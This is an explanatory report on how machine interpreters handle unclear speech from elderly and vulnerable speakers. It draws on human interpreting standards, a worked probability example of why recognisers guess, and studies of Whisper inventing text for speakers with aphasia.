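# How an AI interpreter should handle unclear speech from elderly and vulnerable people

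## What makes interpreting for a vulnerable speaker different?

Machine interpreting translates speech live between people who are talking to each other, with no chance to revise the output. Ding reports in *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026) that early systems served travel, business and healthcare, where talk is fairly predictable, and that platforms now offer them for settings from international conferences to community services. The systems work best when the speaker talks clearly in a standard accent, and it helps if the speaker notices when a reply makes no sense and tries again. Some of the people who most need an interpreter cannot speak that way or notice and correct a misunderstanding.

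In an invented example, an 84-year-old woman on a hospital ward speaks a rural dialect, and a stroke has slurred her speech. A nurse who does not know the dialect uses a phone app to ask whether she is taking her blood thinner. Her answer is short. Her dialect marks the negative with a single unstressed syllable, and because of the slurring nobody could be certain whether she said it. Either she has been taking the pills since Sunday or she has not taken them since Sunday. The app translates her answer, in a pleasant voice and perfect grammar, as "I've been taking them since Sunday." The nurse smiles and writes it down, and the woman sees the smile and nods.

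The nurse heard a rendering, meaning whatever the interpreter says or writes in place of the speaker's words. Everyone in the room thinks the conversation went well, but the note in the file may be the opposite of the truth.

### What a machine interpreter does

In *Bridging the Usability Gap*, Fantinuoli (2026) identifies two features that distinguish machine interpreting from other speech translation. The output must come in real time and serve a live exchange in which people take turns and want something from each other. Film-dubbing software uses much of the same technology, but it doesn't translate for people who are waiting for an answer.

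In consecutive interpreting, the machine waits until the speaker finishes a sentence or a longer turn. In simultaneous interpreting, it translates while the speaker is still talking, so it has to commit to a translation before hearing the whole sentence. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, reports that human simultaneous interpreters trail the speaker by two to five seconds on average. That is not always long enough. The German sentence "Ich nehme die Tabletten seit Sonntag nicht mehr" means that the speaker stopped taking the pills on Sunday, but only the last two words show that she stopped. Consecutive interpreting avoids this problem and leaves a natural pause for a question, so it suits a bedside better.

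Interpreting can also happen within one language. In June 2026, the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) adopted its *Guidelines for Quality Interpreting in Judicial Proceedings*, under which courts should offer plain-language reformulation, or interpreting within the same language, to people who need it to follow a case. While this helps people understand the court, software can now also help listeners understand people with impaired speech by turning it into clear speech. *'Revoice' device gives stroke patients their voice back*, from the University of Cambridge, describes a soft choker for stroke patients with dysarthria, which is slurred or weak speech caused by impaired control of the speech muscles. Sensors pick up vibrations in the throat as the patient mouths words, and software turns them into sentences. The listener can understand these sentences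 but cannot tell whether they are the patient's own.

### Kinds of ambiguity

Speech is ambiguous when, as heard, it supports more than one reading. The simplest kind of ambiguity is in the sounds. English "fifteen" and "fifty" differ in their stress and a final n, and slurring can blur both, which can be dangerous if the number is a dose. Systems can also misrecognise clear speech. In February 2026, Ding ran five commercial systems on English recordings of native speakers with standard accents, feeding the audio straight into the software. When a speaker mentioned "raw computing power", one system recognised "raw" as "rule" and another as "real", and both translated the wrong word into Chinese.

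A system can also recognise a word correctly but misunderstand its meaning. An interviewee in the same recordings described the steady progress of AI models as a march that "has just been constant". Four of the five systems took this to be the month of March, but none of the 26 human interpreters whom Ding used for comparison did.

It can also be unclear whom a speaker is referring to. If a patient says, "My sister came with my daughter, and she took the pills home," either woman could have the pills. An interpreter working from Turkish into English may have to settle even more than the speaker did, because Turkish uses one pronoun for "he" and "she" and English usually requires a choice. A wrong choice may do no harm until days later, when the ward needs the pills back and calls the wrong relative.

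Dialect and idiom can make an ambiguous phrase sound like a plain statement. For *Designing Beyond Language*, Huang, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 patient navigators in the United States, who accompany Spanish-speaking patients to appointments, translate for them and help them use the healthcare system. One navigator, a native Spanish speaker from Mexico, recalled a conversation about seizures in which a Guatemalan student described his condition as "falling asleep". A word-for-word translation would have been correct, but it would have sent a doctor looking for a sleep problem.

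Finally, the speech itself can be incoherent. A man says that he fell in the kitchen yesterday and, a moment later, that he has not been out of bed since Monday. Perhaps he has the days wrong, is remembering an older fall, or is confused in a way his doctor ought to know about, and translation cannot settle which. CEPEJ treats such incoherence as ordinary in testimony, where people hesitate, start again, contradict themselves and use gestures in place of words.

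### Doubt in the hearing and doubt in the speech

A competent human listener would understand Ding's examples. The speaker did say "raw", and "march" plainly meant progress, so the errors came from the machine. But even the best listener could not tell from the speaker's words whether the sister or the daughter has the pills.

In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for written questions put to large language models, the text-generating systems behind most current chatbots. "Who won the championship in 2024?" is unclear to anybody because it names no sport, while a precise question about an obscure fact is unclear only to a model that lacks the fact. Doubt that comes from the input is called aleatoric uncertainty and is a reason to ask for clarification or abstain. Doubt that comes from the model's own limits is called epistemic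 uncertainty and is a reason to hedge, consult another tool or improve the model.

A rough test is whether a person at the bedside who knows the dialect would also be unsure what the patient meant. If that person would understand her, the fault is in the software's speech recognition or language processing. Asking the patient to repeat herself may then only tire her, because the software may mishear the same word again. She needs someone who knows the dialect. If a dialect speaker would be just as unsure, only the patient can settle the meaning, and somebody has to ask her.

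The woman with the blood thinner may have pronounced the negative syllable so faintly that the system missed it, or she may have dropped it altogether. Both cases can produce the same result in the software, two candidate sentences with similar probabilities.

An AI interpreter can also recognize a speaker's words correctly and still misinterpret them. Ding checked each system's major errors against the transcript it displayed. In a prepared speech, four of the strongest system's five major errors followed a recognition error, such as a wrong word or sentence break. In an unscripted interview, only 18.2% of the same system's major errors did. In most cases, it had the right words but misinterpreted them. A patient's account of her week is much more like the interview than the speech.

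Software is not yet good at spotting ambiguity even in clean text, and slurred audio can only make that harder. On three benchmarks of ambiguous questions, the best method that Nahum and colleagues tried scored about 63 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation of ambiguous questions from clear ones.

### Faithfulness and fluency

Faithfulness is the degree to which a rendering conveys exactly what the speaker said. Fluency is the degree to which it sounds natural and well formed. The two are usually compatible, but they conflict in translating the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett", where the ending of "Lehrerin" shows that the teacher is a woman. "My teacher is nice" sounds natural but drops that fact, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd.

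The example comes from *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025), which proves that the conflict between accuracy and naturalness is general. The paper measures naturalness by how closely a system's whole output resembles text originally written in the target language. By this measure, a system that ignored its input and produced random well-formed sentences would be perfectly natural but useless. As the required level of naturalness rises, the best accuracy that any system can reach never rises. Under a common condition on how naturalness is measured, each further gain in naturalness also lowers the best possible accuracy by more than the last.

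A system far below the limit can still become both more accurate and more natural. The trade-off matters near the limit, which good systems are approaching. The proof applies to written translation and to whole bodies of output, and many single sentences can be translated both accurately and naturally. Still, it shows that raising a single score high enough would not achieve both.

An interpreter can also add things the speaker never said. A patient using the Revoice device mouthed three words, which the Cambridge announcement gives as "We go hospital", and nodded twice to have the device expand them. The output began, "Even though it's getting a bit late, I'm still feeling uncomfortable", followed by a request to go to the hospital. The software got the late hour from the clock and inferred frustration from a raised heart rate. The patient had mouthed nothing about discomfort, but a triage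 nurse would probably write it down as a symptom.

The device's designers had a decent reason to expand short phrases into longer sentences. *Wearable intelligent throat enables natural speech in stroke patients with dysarthria* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that patients with dysarthria tire even when they silently mouth longer sentences. It also notes that "We go hospital" only looks broken in English, because it is a word-for-word gloss of the normal Chinese for "Let's go to the hospital". "Let's go to the hospital" was therefore both the faithful translation and a fluent one. The bare gloss would have made a competent speaker sound confused, and the expansion added things the patient had not said.

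Conference interpreters use a looser notion of faithfulness. Both Fantinuoli and Sperber and colleagues adopt a rule from the interpreting literature that an interpreter should say what the speaker would have said if fluent in the other language. This rule lets an interpreter quietly correct a slip of the tongue, which is sensible when the interpreter can be sure what the speaker meant. But nobody at the bedside of the woman with the blood thinner knows what she meant, so "no more and no less" is the safer standard.

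Fantinuoli observes that in such cases current systems typically voice the most probable reading and give no sign that there was another. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports a similar pattern in text, where language models could recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it but otherwise rarely indicated that it was ambiguous. Fluent output makes this worse, because the nurse has only its fluency to judge by. Ding points out that an omission leaves a listener with less information, while a distortion can leave her with wrong information and no sign that it is wrong. Ding infers this from the pattern of errors and did not test it on listeners, but it is hard to see how the nurse would have known of the error.

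### Who is vulnerable

People often catch misunderstandings in the course of a conversation. A tourist who asks for the station and gets directions to a church, for example, will ask again. In interpreting, a speaker is vulnerable when this checking fails and a mistranslation is likely to cause harm.

The first difference is that a vulnerable speaker may be unable to check the translation. The woman on the ward does not know the nurse's language, so she cannot judge the translation by ear. All five systems that Ding tested displayed a transcript of the original speech next to the translation, but the transcript would help her only if she could read it. The navigators told Huang and colleagues about some patients who could read neither English nor Spanish.

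Deference also makes a patient's confirmation less reliable. One navigator explained that for many patients "the translator is the authority", so they sit and nod, and often leave saying that they did not understand. Patients may also give the answer the doctor seems to want, as when families who sleep beside their babies tell the doctor that they use a crib. A nod is therefore very weak confirmation, and so is a "yes" to "Did I get that right?"

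Vulnerable speakers may also leave errors uncorrected because they depend on the listener. The person who hears the interpretation often decides about their pain relief, discharge or money, so contradicting that person can feel risky. Many of the navigators' clients had no legal residence status and feared that personal details would reach the immigration authorities. These are second-hand accounts from 14 people who work with Spanish speakers, and Huang and colleagues did not interview patients. But the problem is not limited to Spanish speakers. An old man whose son runs the household and holds the phone also has reasons not to correct an error.

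Fatigue shortens the conversation, so the speaker may never make a third attempt at the same sentence. A woman with dementia may forget what she said within half a minute and so be unable to compare it with what the nurse repeats back. Misinterpreting her is also riskier when she is talking to a nurse than when she is ordering soup, even if she is just as tired and deferential.

Age alone does not make anyone vulnerable. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, takes a similar approach to whether a person can make her own decisions. Others must assume that she can unless someone establishes otherwise, and they may not infer that she cannot merely from her age or appearance. Capacity under the Act also concerns a particular matter at a particular time. Vulnerability in interpreting likewise depends on the person and the situation. A retired judge of 90 with clear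 speech and good English may need no special care, while a concussed man of 30 in a police cell needs a lot. A system that slowed down and double-checked everybody over 75 would insult the judge without helping the younger man.

Under the Act, one ground for finding that a person cannot make a decision is that she cannot communicate it by any means. A garbled interpretation can make a capable woman appear to meet that test. An interpreter that makes confused speech sound coherent can also hide the confusion from the people who ought to notice it.

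### Five possible responses

Professional interpreters in doubt avoid guessing, as Sperber and colleagues put it, and work through a series of fallbacks that runs from simplifying a minor detail to refusing to go on. A machine has five comparable options. Which of them fits depends mainly on the stakes and on where the doubt lies. For the woman with the blood thinner they would look like this:

- Render: voice the best-supported reading without comment ("I've been taking them since Sunday").
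- Ask: put a clarification request to the speaker, openly and in the interpreter's own name ("This is the interpreter. When did you last take a pill?").
- Flag: tell the listener which part is uncertain, if possible with the competing readings ("She either has or has not taken them since Sunday").
- Keep the wording: give a verbatim rendering, with its hesitations, repetitions, errors and contradictions ("The pills, since Sunday, I... since Sunday").
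- Hand over: stop the machine rendering and pass the conversation to a qualified human, here one who knows the dialect.

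## What do human interpreters do when a statement is unclear?

Professional interpreters have routines for asking a speaker questions, warning a listener and handing over to a colleague, and these routines depend on everyone knowing whose words they are hearing. An interpreter normally speaks in the first person, as the speaker. In an example from NLADA, the American association of legal aid lawyers and public defenders, a litigant says in Spanish that he never signed a contract, and the interpreter says "I never signed a contract" rather than "he never signed a contract". Because "I" means the litigant, an interpreter with a question of her own has to step out of that role and make clear to everyone that she is speaking for herself.

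### Stepping out of the speaker's voice

Suppose a professional interpreter who knew the dialect had been at the bedside of the woman with the blood thinner. The interpreter could not have been certain of the slurred syllable either, but she would not have guessed. She would first have told the nurse that she had a question for the patient. *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005), from the US National Council on Interpreting in Health Care, gives a model sentence for this that begins "I, the interpreter, did not understand". She would then have told the patient the same thing in dialect and asked one short question. Finally, she would have gone back to speaking as the patient and told the nurse, "I haven't taken them since Sunday." The nurse would know that the interpreter had asked something and that the answer came from the patient.

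Court interpreters need the judge's permission before they ask a speaker to clarify. The Judicial Council of California's *Professional Standards and Ethics for California Court Interpreters* (2013) gives the example of a witness who uses the Spanish word "pinzas", which can mean tweezers, pliers, clothespins or claws. The interpreter tells the judge that the word has several meanings and spells it for the court reporter. The judge then asks the witness, tells the lawyer to ask, or lets the interpreter do it. An interpreter who asks must report both the question and the answer, for instance that she asked what the witness meant and he indicated pliers. She must also keep the exchange short and go back to the judge if the meaning is still unclear.

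If only one word was unclear, an interpreter can ask about that word without making the speaker start again, for example by asking whether the last part was "did" or "didn't go to the store". In the California manual this question goes to a lawyer, but it fits the woman on the ward almost exactly. The interpreter could ask her, "Have you taken them since Sunday, or not taken them?" She can answer in a few words, but not with a nod.

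The manual also warns interpreters against giving two alternative translations as if the speaker had said both. If a witness confidently mentions his glasses, translating this as "eyeglasses or spectacles" makes him sound hesitant. An interpreter who is unsure which meaning a word has must say so in her own name, and an AI interpreter needs to do the same when it flags a doubt. If it said "I have, or have not, taken them since Sunday" as the patient, it would suggest that she had lost track of her pills, when the doubt was the interpreter's.

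Interpreters correct themselves openly too. In California they say "interpreter correction" first, so that the record does not attribute the change to the witness. NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples*, which accompanies a draft revision of the council's code, encourages interpreters to watch for later context that shows an earlier word choice was wrong. If the woman on the ward mentions ten minutes later that her pills ran out at the weekend, the interpreter can go back to the answer about Sunday before anyone acts on it.

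Interpreters sometimes need to hand over a case before the first question. Under Nevada Courts' *Code of Professional Responsibility Commentary* (2025), an interpreter may talk informally with a person before taking the case, listening to accent, rhythm and word choice to find out whether she can do the job. The NCIHC draft contains similar advice for an unfamiliar regional variety. The interpreter works out how much she understands and asks for a colleague who knows the variety better. If there is none, she warns everyone that she may have to ask more questions than usual. She should also refuse to substitute a different language for the patient's own, such as Spanish for a patient who speaks a Mayan language, on the grounds that it is close enough. A nurse who sets an app to the national language for a dialect speaker makes much the same substitution, but without warning anyone.

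### Medical rules and court rules

Both professions start by requiring completeness. NCIHC requires medical interpreters to render every message "without adding, omitting, or substituting", and lists transparency among its standards for accuracy. The drafters surveyed 632 interpreters and 141 other people, and more than 90% of respondents approved almost every proposed standard. The survey measured agreement about good practice, and tired interpreters may well fall short of it.

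Under the California manual, an interpreter who has not heard something or does not know a term must tell the judge. She may not bluff, "gloss over problem terms", or leave out the unclear part. In Nevada, interpreters must interpret even rambling or incoherent statements and apparent misstatements.

The two professions differ over ambiguity that the interpreter did not cause. If a lawyer asks "Where did the car hit you?", meaning either the place on the road or the part of the body, a Californian interpreter should keep the question ambiguous if the other language allows it, and opposing counsel can object. If a witness answers a lawyer's double negative with a "no" that could mean either thing, she translates it simply as "no". She also may not simplify a question for a witness who seems confused, because the witness, or the lawyer who called him, is responsible for saying that he has not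 understood.

That restraint makes sense in a courtroom, where lawyers can object, but at a bedside there is usually nobody to do so. A nurse who asks "You're not still taking these, are you?" and hears "No" may write down the wrong thing, even if the interpreter renders the answer faithfully. Medical interpreters therefore have more room to act. Under the draft revision, they watch for signs that a listener has misunderstood and step in if nobody else does. Even then, they should give the patient and the doctor a chance to clear up the misunderstanding themselves.

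The revision also changes the kind of rule an interpreter follows. NCIHC's *Introduction to the Revised Code* describes a framework for judging each situation by its likely outcome, and rejects rigid rules to be obeyed blindly. One prompt for interpreters is "Am I fully confident I understand what was said?" An interpreter can ask herself this mid-sentence, but a developer who wants software to do the equivalent has to define "confident" and decide how much less confidence is enough for a remark about the weather than for a medication dose.

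### Who should clear up the ambiguity?

Guideline 10 of the CEPEJ guidelines gives judges and lawyers the duty to settle ambiguities. They should do this openly on the record, and should not expect interpreters to resolve them silently.

According to paragraph 43, ambiguity is a normal feature of speech and can come from vague references, unfinished statements, unclear pronouns or expressions tied to a culture. An interpreter who resolves it has to assume something, and may change the meaning. The conclusion in paragraph 44 is that the original speaker must clarify, which protects accuracy, fairness and the reliability of the record, and that nobody should expect interpreters to "repair" unclear statements. Under paragraph 45, the judge should ask about unclear references, dates or expressions before the hearing moves on. Otherwise the parties may argue months later about what the witness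 meant.

The guidelines illustrate this elsewhere with an example about gestures. A witness points at a photograph and says, "It happened right there." The judge asks him to put the place into words, and he answers that it was at the entrance to the parking area. The interpreter renders his answer, which puts the location on the record without the interpreter adding anything.

CEPEJ makes no exception for vulnerable witnesses. Interpreters still may not simplify or resolve ambiguity on their own, and they must preserve hesitations and silences. Any clarification must come from the speaker through the normal procedure. Judges should authorise interpreters at the start to ask for repetition or a slower pace. This helps because an interpreter who keeps stopping can look incompetent.

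Guideline 10 has no fallback for speakers who cannot clarify what they said. A man with dementia may give a different answer each time the judge asks, and a witness with aphasia, a loss of language ability after brain damage, may know exactly what happened but be unable to find the word. The guideline's logic still implies that the interpreter should not guess, so the ambiguity has to stay in the record until there is other evidence or someone finds a better way for the speaker to communicate.

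### Two models for impaired speech

Two existing systems provide human helpers for people whose speech is hard to understand in their own language, but give those helpers very different powers.

In the United States, people with speech disabilities can make phone calls through a speech-to-speech relay service, in which a trained communications assistant listens to the caller and repeats the words clearly to the other person. The federal rule, 47 CFR 64.604, forbids the assistant to alter the conversation intentionally and requires verbatim relay unless the user asks for a summary. The assistant may also help with the call, as long as she does not interfere with the user's independence, the user keeps control of the conversation, and the user does not object. A caller making several calls can ask the assistant to remember details from one to the next, but the assistant may keep the information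 only until those calls are finished.

England and Wales allow more active help in criminal trials. Under the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, a court can let a witness give evidence through an intermediary if the witness's age, disability or mental condition would otherwise reduce the quality of the evidence. Registered intermediaries, many of them speech and language therapists, assess the witness before the hearing and advise the court on how to phrase questions. During the evidence they pass on questions and answers, and may explain either as far as necessary for the other person to understand. A large part of their job is making questions easier, which a Californian interpreter may not do.

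An intermediary who explains an answer could easily put words in the witness's mouth, so the Act sets checks on this power. The judge and the lawyers must be able to see and hear the examination and to communicate with the intermediary. The intermediary declares that she will perform her function faithfully, and the law of perjury applies to her as it does to an interpreter. She has also met the witness beforehand so, unlike a stranger or an app on first use, she knows something of how he communicates.

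In both systems, somebody can catch the helper's mistake. On a relay call, the caller speaks the same language as the assistant, so they can hear the repeated sentence and object. In court, the judge and lawyers can stop an explanation that goes further than the answer did. The woman on the ward has no such check. Under the relay rule, her failure to object would not show that the interpretation was right, and the nurse cannot compare the English with the original.

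### The case for silent repair

Conference interpreters defend a freer practice, and the papers on machine interpreting draw mostly on them. The rule that an interpreter should say what a fluent speaker would have said appears in a handbook by Roderick Jones. Fantinuoli relies on this handbook, as do Sperber and colleagues. Jones even says that an interpreter must "betray" speakers to be faithful to them.

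If a speaker says "million" where the context plainly requires "billion" and the interpreter repeats the slip, the audience may think she made it and stop trusting the rest of what she says. Jones therefore advises her to correct it silently, or to voice her doubt without embarrassing the speaker. Interpreters may also tone down a rude remark that the speaker immediately regrets. They drop hesitations and rhetorical repetitions, and a consecutive rendering should take about three quarters as long as the original. But they must leave deliberate content unchanged, including bad arguments, insults and lies.

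The California manual gives the opposite advice. Interpreters must never correct a speaker's error, even if they have the same worry that listeners will blame them for it. Conference delegates want the speaker's argument, while jurors have to decide how far to believe the speaker, and mistakes help them decide.

Jones's view has support outside conference interpreting. A word-for-word rendering can be as unfair to a speaker as an embellished one, as when a gloss like "We go hospital" makes a competent Chinese speaker sound confused. The Nevada commentary rejects literal renderings that distort the meaning. In NCIHC's *Core Values*, fidelity to a message includes the speaker's intended meaning, tone, style and goals. But Jones does not allow guessing. The fallbacks that Sperber and colleagues take from him let an interpreter simplify only minor details. If she is unsure of something important,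 she asks the speaker or, if she can't, admits that she has failed.

Nobody defends guessing about something important. The disagreement is only about what to do when an interpreter feels sure that the speaker meant something other than the words she heard. Sperber and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting scholars disagree about how eagerly to correct speakers, and that their paper concentrates on conferences and largely leaves out dialogue interpreting.

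### When the speaker cannot object

Silent repair is fairly safe at a conference. The speaker is usually articulate and has prepared what to say. If the interpreter changes a figure wrongly, a delegate may notice that it doesn't match the slide, or the speaker may hear an odd question afterwards and correct the error.

Suppose a patient tells a doctor, through an interpreter, that he takes fifty milligrams of warfarin every evening. Daily doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, rarely exceed ten milligrams, so an interpreter who knew this would feel fairly sure that he meant five. If she follows the rule for slips of the tongue, she says "five". But he may have misread the box and swallowed ten tablets a night. A doctor who heard "fifty" would order a blood test at once, and a doctor who hears "five" has no reason to. The patient does not understand the English, so he will not know that she changed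 his answer. The answers that are most harmful to change also tend to look the most abnormal, so interpreters are more tempted to correct them.

Jones's view holds only for language. An interpreter should render a patient's normal grammar as normal grammar, find an equivalent for an idiom, and match the patient's level of politeness. The California manual tells interpreters not to imitate a stutter that comes from a physical or psychological condition. None of this changes what the patient claimed. Doses, dates, names, negatives and who did what to whom are claims, and an interpreter should not change them without the patient's consent, even when confident about what the patient meant.

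The interpreter can still act on a suspicion if she does it openly. The NCIHC draft has a procedure for patients who speak some of the clinician's language and may have said something they did not mean. The interpreter translates their words back to them so that they can confirm or change them before the clinician takes them as fact. Similarly, she could tell the doctor that she is checking what the man with the warfarin said, then ask him how many tablets he takes and what colour they are. If he cannot give a clear answer, she should tell the doctor that he said "fifty" and that she doubts it.

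The strict court rule also has a weakness. It protects the speaker's words but relies on other people to notice when those words have misled someone, and a frail patient may be alone with a listener who hasn't noticed. An interpreter for such a patient needs to follow the court rule on content but also needs permission to interrupt, as medical interpreters have.

### What machines lack

Most of these moves are easy to put into words. A phone app could already say "This is the interpreter, I did not hear that." According to Fantinuoli, AI interpreters lack error management, meaning a set of ways to recover from trouble and a mechanism for deciding when to use one. In 2025, Sperber and colleagues described speech translation systems as having very few possible actions, such as choosing a language pair or detecting when to start and stop. They suggest that the rules for good interpreting could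 go into a prompt or into training, and that the hard part may be choosing when to apply each one.

Current systems also work from sound alone. A human interpreter can see a patient point to her left side while saying "here", or notice that she has taken out her dentures. Fantinuoli proposes that systems keep track of the whole conversation and take in gestures, gaze and documents as well as speech. A system would monitor itself for signs of trouble, weigh the risk of an error against the drawbacks of a delay, and then proceed, hedge, omit the doubtful words or ask.

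A sample instruction in the same paper shows how easily this could go wrong at a bedside. If the system's estimate of its speech recognition falls below 0.75, or its estimate of translation quality below 0.6, it should paraphrase cautiously and add a hedge such as "approximately", or leave out the uncertain words. Fantinuoli offers this as a proof of concept whose thresholds would need calibration for each setting, but the actions need as much attention as the thresholds. The California manual forbids leaving out doubtful words. Adding a hedge is worse, because "I take approximately fifteen milligrams" makes the patient sound vague about her dose when the doubt was about the speech recognition. In a clinic, a low estimate ought to prompt the interpreter to ask a question or flag the doubt in its own name.

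An AI interpreter would need a clear way to show when it is asking its own question instead of interpreting. A human interpreter can turn her head, change her tone and call herself "the interpreter". A system that reproduces the patient's voice would confuse people if it also asked its questions in that voice, so it needs a second voice or a distinct sound for them. It can also show a doubtful word on the nurse's screen while the conversation continues, an option a human interpreter lacks.

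Sperber and colleagues do not settle whether people want a machine to correct speech silently. They suggest that users might accept corrections only from a human, or only if the screen shows the change. That may be a matter of preference for a speaker who can read the screen and object. The woman on the ward can do neither, so showing the correction would help her only if the nurse stopped to ask about it.

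## Why do machine interpreters guess when the speech is unclear?

A machine interpreter guesses because its developers built it to output the most probable sentence, even when another is almost as probable. The software usually assigns probabilities to competing words, but both main designs discard this information before the nurse hears the translation, though at different points.

### A chain of programs or a single model

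The older design, a cascade, chains three programs. Speech recognition (ASR) turns the audio into text, machine translation turns the text into the other language, and speech synthesis reads the result aloud. Two Google engineers, Misiunas and Ablavatski (2025), report in *Real-time speech-to-speech translation* that such chains lag four to five seconds behind the speaker and accumulate errors at each stage.

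The newer design is a single "end-to-end" model that turns speech in one language into speech in another. In Google's version, one half of the model compresses the last ten seconds of sound into a set of numbers. The other half uses those numbers, and its own output so far, to predict the translated speech in slices of about a tenth of a second. It also predicts some text, which guides the audio. The delay falls to about two seconds.

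Google put this model into its Meet video calls and Pixel 10 phones, at first only between English and five other European languages. The phones also use a cascade to cover more languages, so a patient with a less common language was more likely to get the cascade. In June 2026 Google released a live translator for more than 70 languages, described in *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*. It is based on Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026). Cascades still often match or outperform single models in recent tests, according to *PiDA* (2026), a paper on Vietnamese speech translation.

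### Where the doubt gets lost

A speech recogniser usually keeps several candidate transcripts and ranks them, but a conventional cascade passes only the top one to the translation program. Min, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When End-to-End is Overkill*, measured how many of the speakers' words this loses. On English recordings, the top transcript contained 92.0% of the words the speakers used, and the top 20 together contained 95.5%. In one case, the top transcript had "rays" where the speaker said "race", and a lower-ranked transcript had the correct word. When the team translated each of the top five transcripts, the top-ranked one gave the best translation only 45% of the time.

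Suppose the recogniser finds two transcripts nearly equally likely for the woman with the blood thinner, one with the negative and one without. The translation program receives only one of them, with no sign that the other existed. It may give its translation a very high confidence score, but that score applies only to the sentence it received, which she may never have said.

Mistakes in the transcript can cause serious errors in later steps. In the *PiDA* tests, translating a speech recogniser's transcript instead of a correct one lowered the translation's BLEU score by 6.8 to 10.6 points, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation. In an example from *VākQA* (2026), a recogniser working in Telugu, a language of southern India, replaced the word for ringworm with an unrelated, similar-sounding word. A question-answering program answered "fungus" when given the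 correct text and "heat" when given the faulty transcript.

Min and colleagues gave their translation program five possible transcripts of the same speech instead of one, and quality rose slightly. This helps when only one candidate makes sense, as when "ledger" is misheard as "lecture" in "an immutable distributed lecture". It would do little for the woman on the ward, because she could plausibly be saying either that she takes the pills or that she doesn't, and the program still outputs only one sentence.

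Some developers use a language model to tidy the transcript, but the model can overcorrect, replacing correctly recognised words with more common or more grammatical ones. This is a particular danger for people with impaired speech. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that general language models given a simple instruction often introduced more errors than they fixed.

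A single model doesn't pass a transcript to another model, so the original sound stays available to it for longer. It still discards uncertainty about what was said, but a little at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next unit of output, produces one of them, and builds the next step on that choice. Once it has produced "I've been taking", the rest of the sentence has to fit those words. The documentation for Google's *Gemini 3.5 Live translate* lists two outputs, translated speech and a text transcript. An app that receives only those two has no alternative interpretation to show the nurse.

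### Choosing the most probable sentence

Classical speech recognition makes the guess explicit. Given the audio A, the software looks for the word sequence W that maximises

P(A | W) × P(W)

P(A | W) is the probability of the audio A if the speaker said W. P(W), called the prior, is the probability of W before considering the audio, and it depends on how common the phrase is. The product P(A | W) × P(W) comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of W given the audio as P(A | W) × P(W) / P(A). P(A) is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one is most probable.

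The prior usually helps. It lets a recogniser prefer "race" to "rays" in a sentence about a race. But it can also outweigh the sound of what the speaker said. Suppose the woman says that she has not taken her pills since Sunday, and the recogniser is choosing between that sentence and the same one without "not". In the text it learned from, the version without "not" is four times as common. The numbers here are invented.

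| | "taken since Sunday" | "not taken since Sunday" |
|---|---|---|
| P(W), how common the sentence is | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| P(A \| W) if she speaks clearly | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Product for clear speech | 0.00008 | 0.0012 |
| P(A \| W) if she slurs | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Product for slurred speech | 0.0016 | 0.0006 |

When she speaks clearly, the negative sentence wins by 15 to 1. When she slurs, the sounds still favour what she said by 3 to 2, but the prior favours the positive sentence by 4 to 1. The positive sentence therefore wins with a probability of about 73%, and the recogniser outputs it without the 27% probability that she said the negative one.

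With these odds, asking her to repeat herself may not help. If each repetition gave new evidence of the same strength, it would multiply the odds in favour of the negative by 3/2. She would have to say the sentence four times before the negative became more likely than the positive.

The program in this example is working as designed. Its formula gives the best guess if the program must choose one sentence and all mistakes are equally bad. But the formula doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do, and asking her what she said is not one of the options. Tests that give no credit for admitting doubt encourage developers to keep this design.

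### How far this applies to today's models

An end-to-end model learns the probability of the output given the audio directly, so it has no separate P(A | W) and P(W) for an engineer to inspect or rebalance. For such a model, the formula is only an analogy.

Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, is the best-studied example of a system that guesses when the audio carries little information. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) describes the part of Whisper that writes the text as a language model conditioned on the audio. When the audio gives it weak evidence or none, it relies on its prior, meaning the text it learned to expect in training, and still writes fluently. Zolkepli ran 42 recordings of empty rooms through Whisper large-v3, which wrote words for 61.9% of them and at least a punctuation mark for every one. Output that corresponds to nothing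 in the audio is called hallucination. A typical example is "thank you for watching", a common phrase in videos.

*Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports that Whisper produced confident text for both speech and non-speech, although a simple classifier could tell them apart from the model's internal activity. The model therefore contained the information that nobody was speaking.

### Whisper and people with aphasia

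Long pauses leave stretches of a recording without speech, much like a recording of an empty room. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects the transcription of people with aphasia. The recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews in which people with and without aphasia retell fairy tales, describe pictures or talk about their lives. The team cut recordings of 437 English speakers into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. Because invented text tended to differ between runs, they looked for segments whose two transcripts clearly disagreed and contained more words than the speaker had said, then checked those segments by hand.

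About 1% of the Whisper transcripts studied (1.4% in the detailed count) contained invented phrases or sentences. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper's April transcript added an instruction to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and its May transcript added one about dipping sticks in egg wash. Of the inventions, 38% were classed as harmful because they added violence, false associations such as made-up relatives or illnesses, or false authority such as a web address. After a speaker mentioned "whatever rescuer is coming", Whisper added a worker in critical shock.

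The hallucination rate was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. Pauses seem to be part of the reason. On average, 41% of the duration of an aphasic speaker's segment contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% in the control group. In a statistical model that also included age, education and other traits, a larger share of silence was linked to more hallucination, while aphasia itself was only weakly linked to it. The effect of pauses was modest, and among aphasic speakers, segments with invented text were 42.4% silence, compared with 40.6% for the rest. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that very elderly people could face the same problem if their speech is halting, but they did not test this, and age alone showed no clear link to hallucination in their model.

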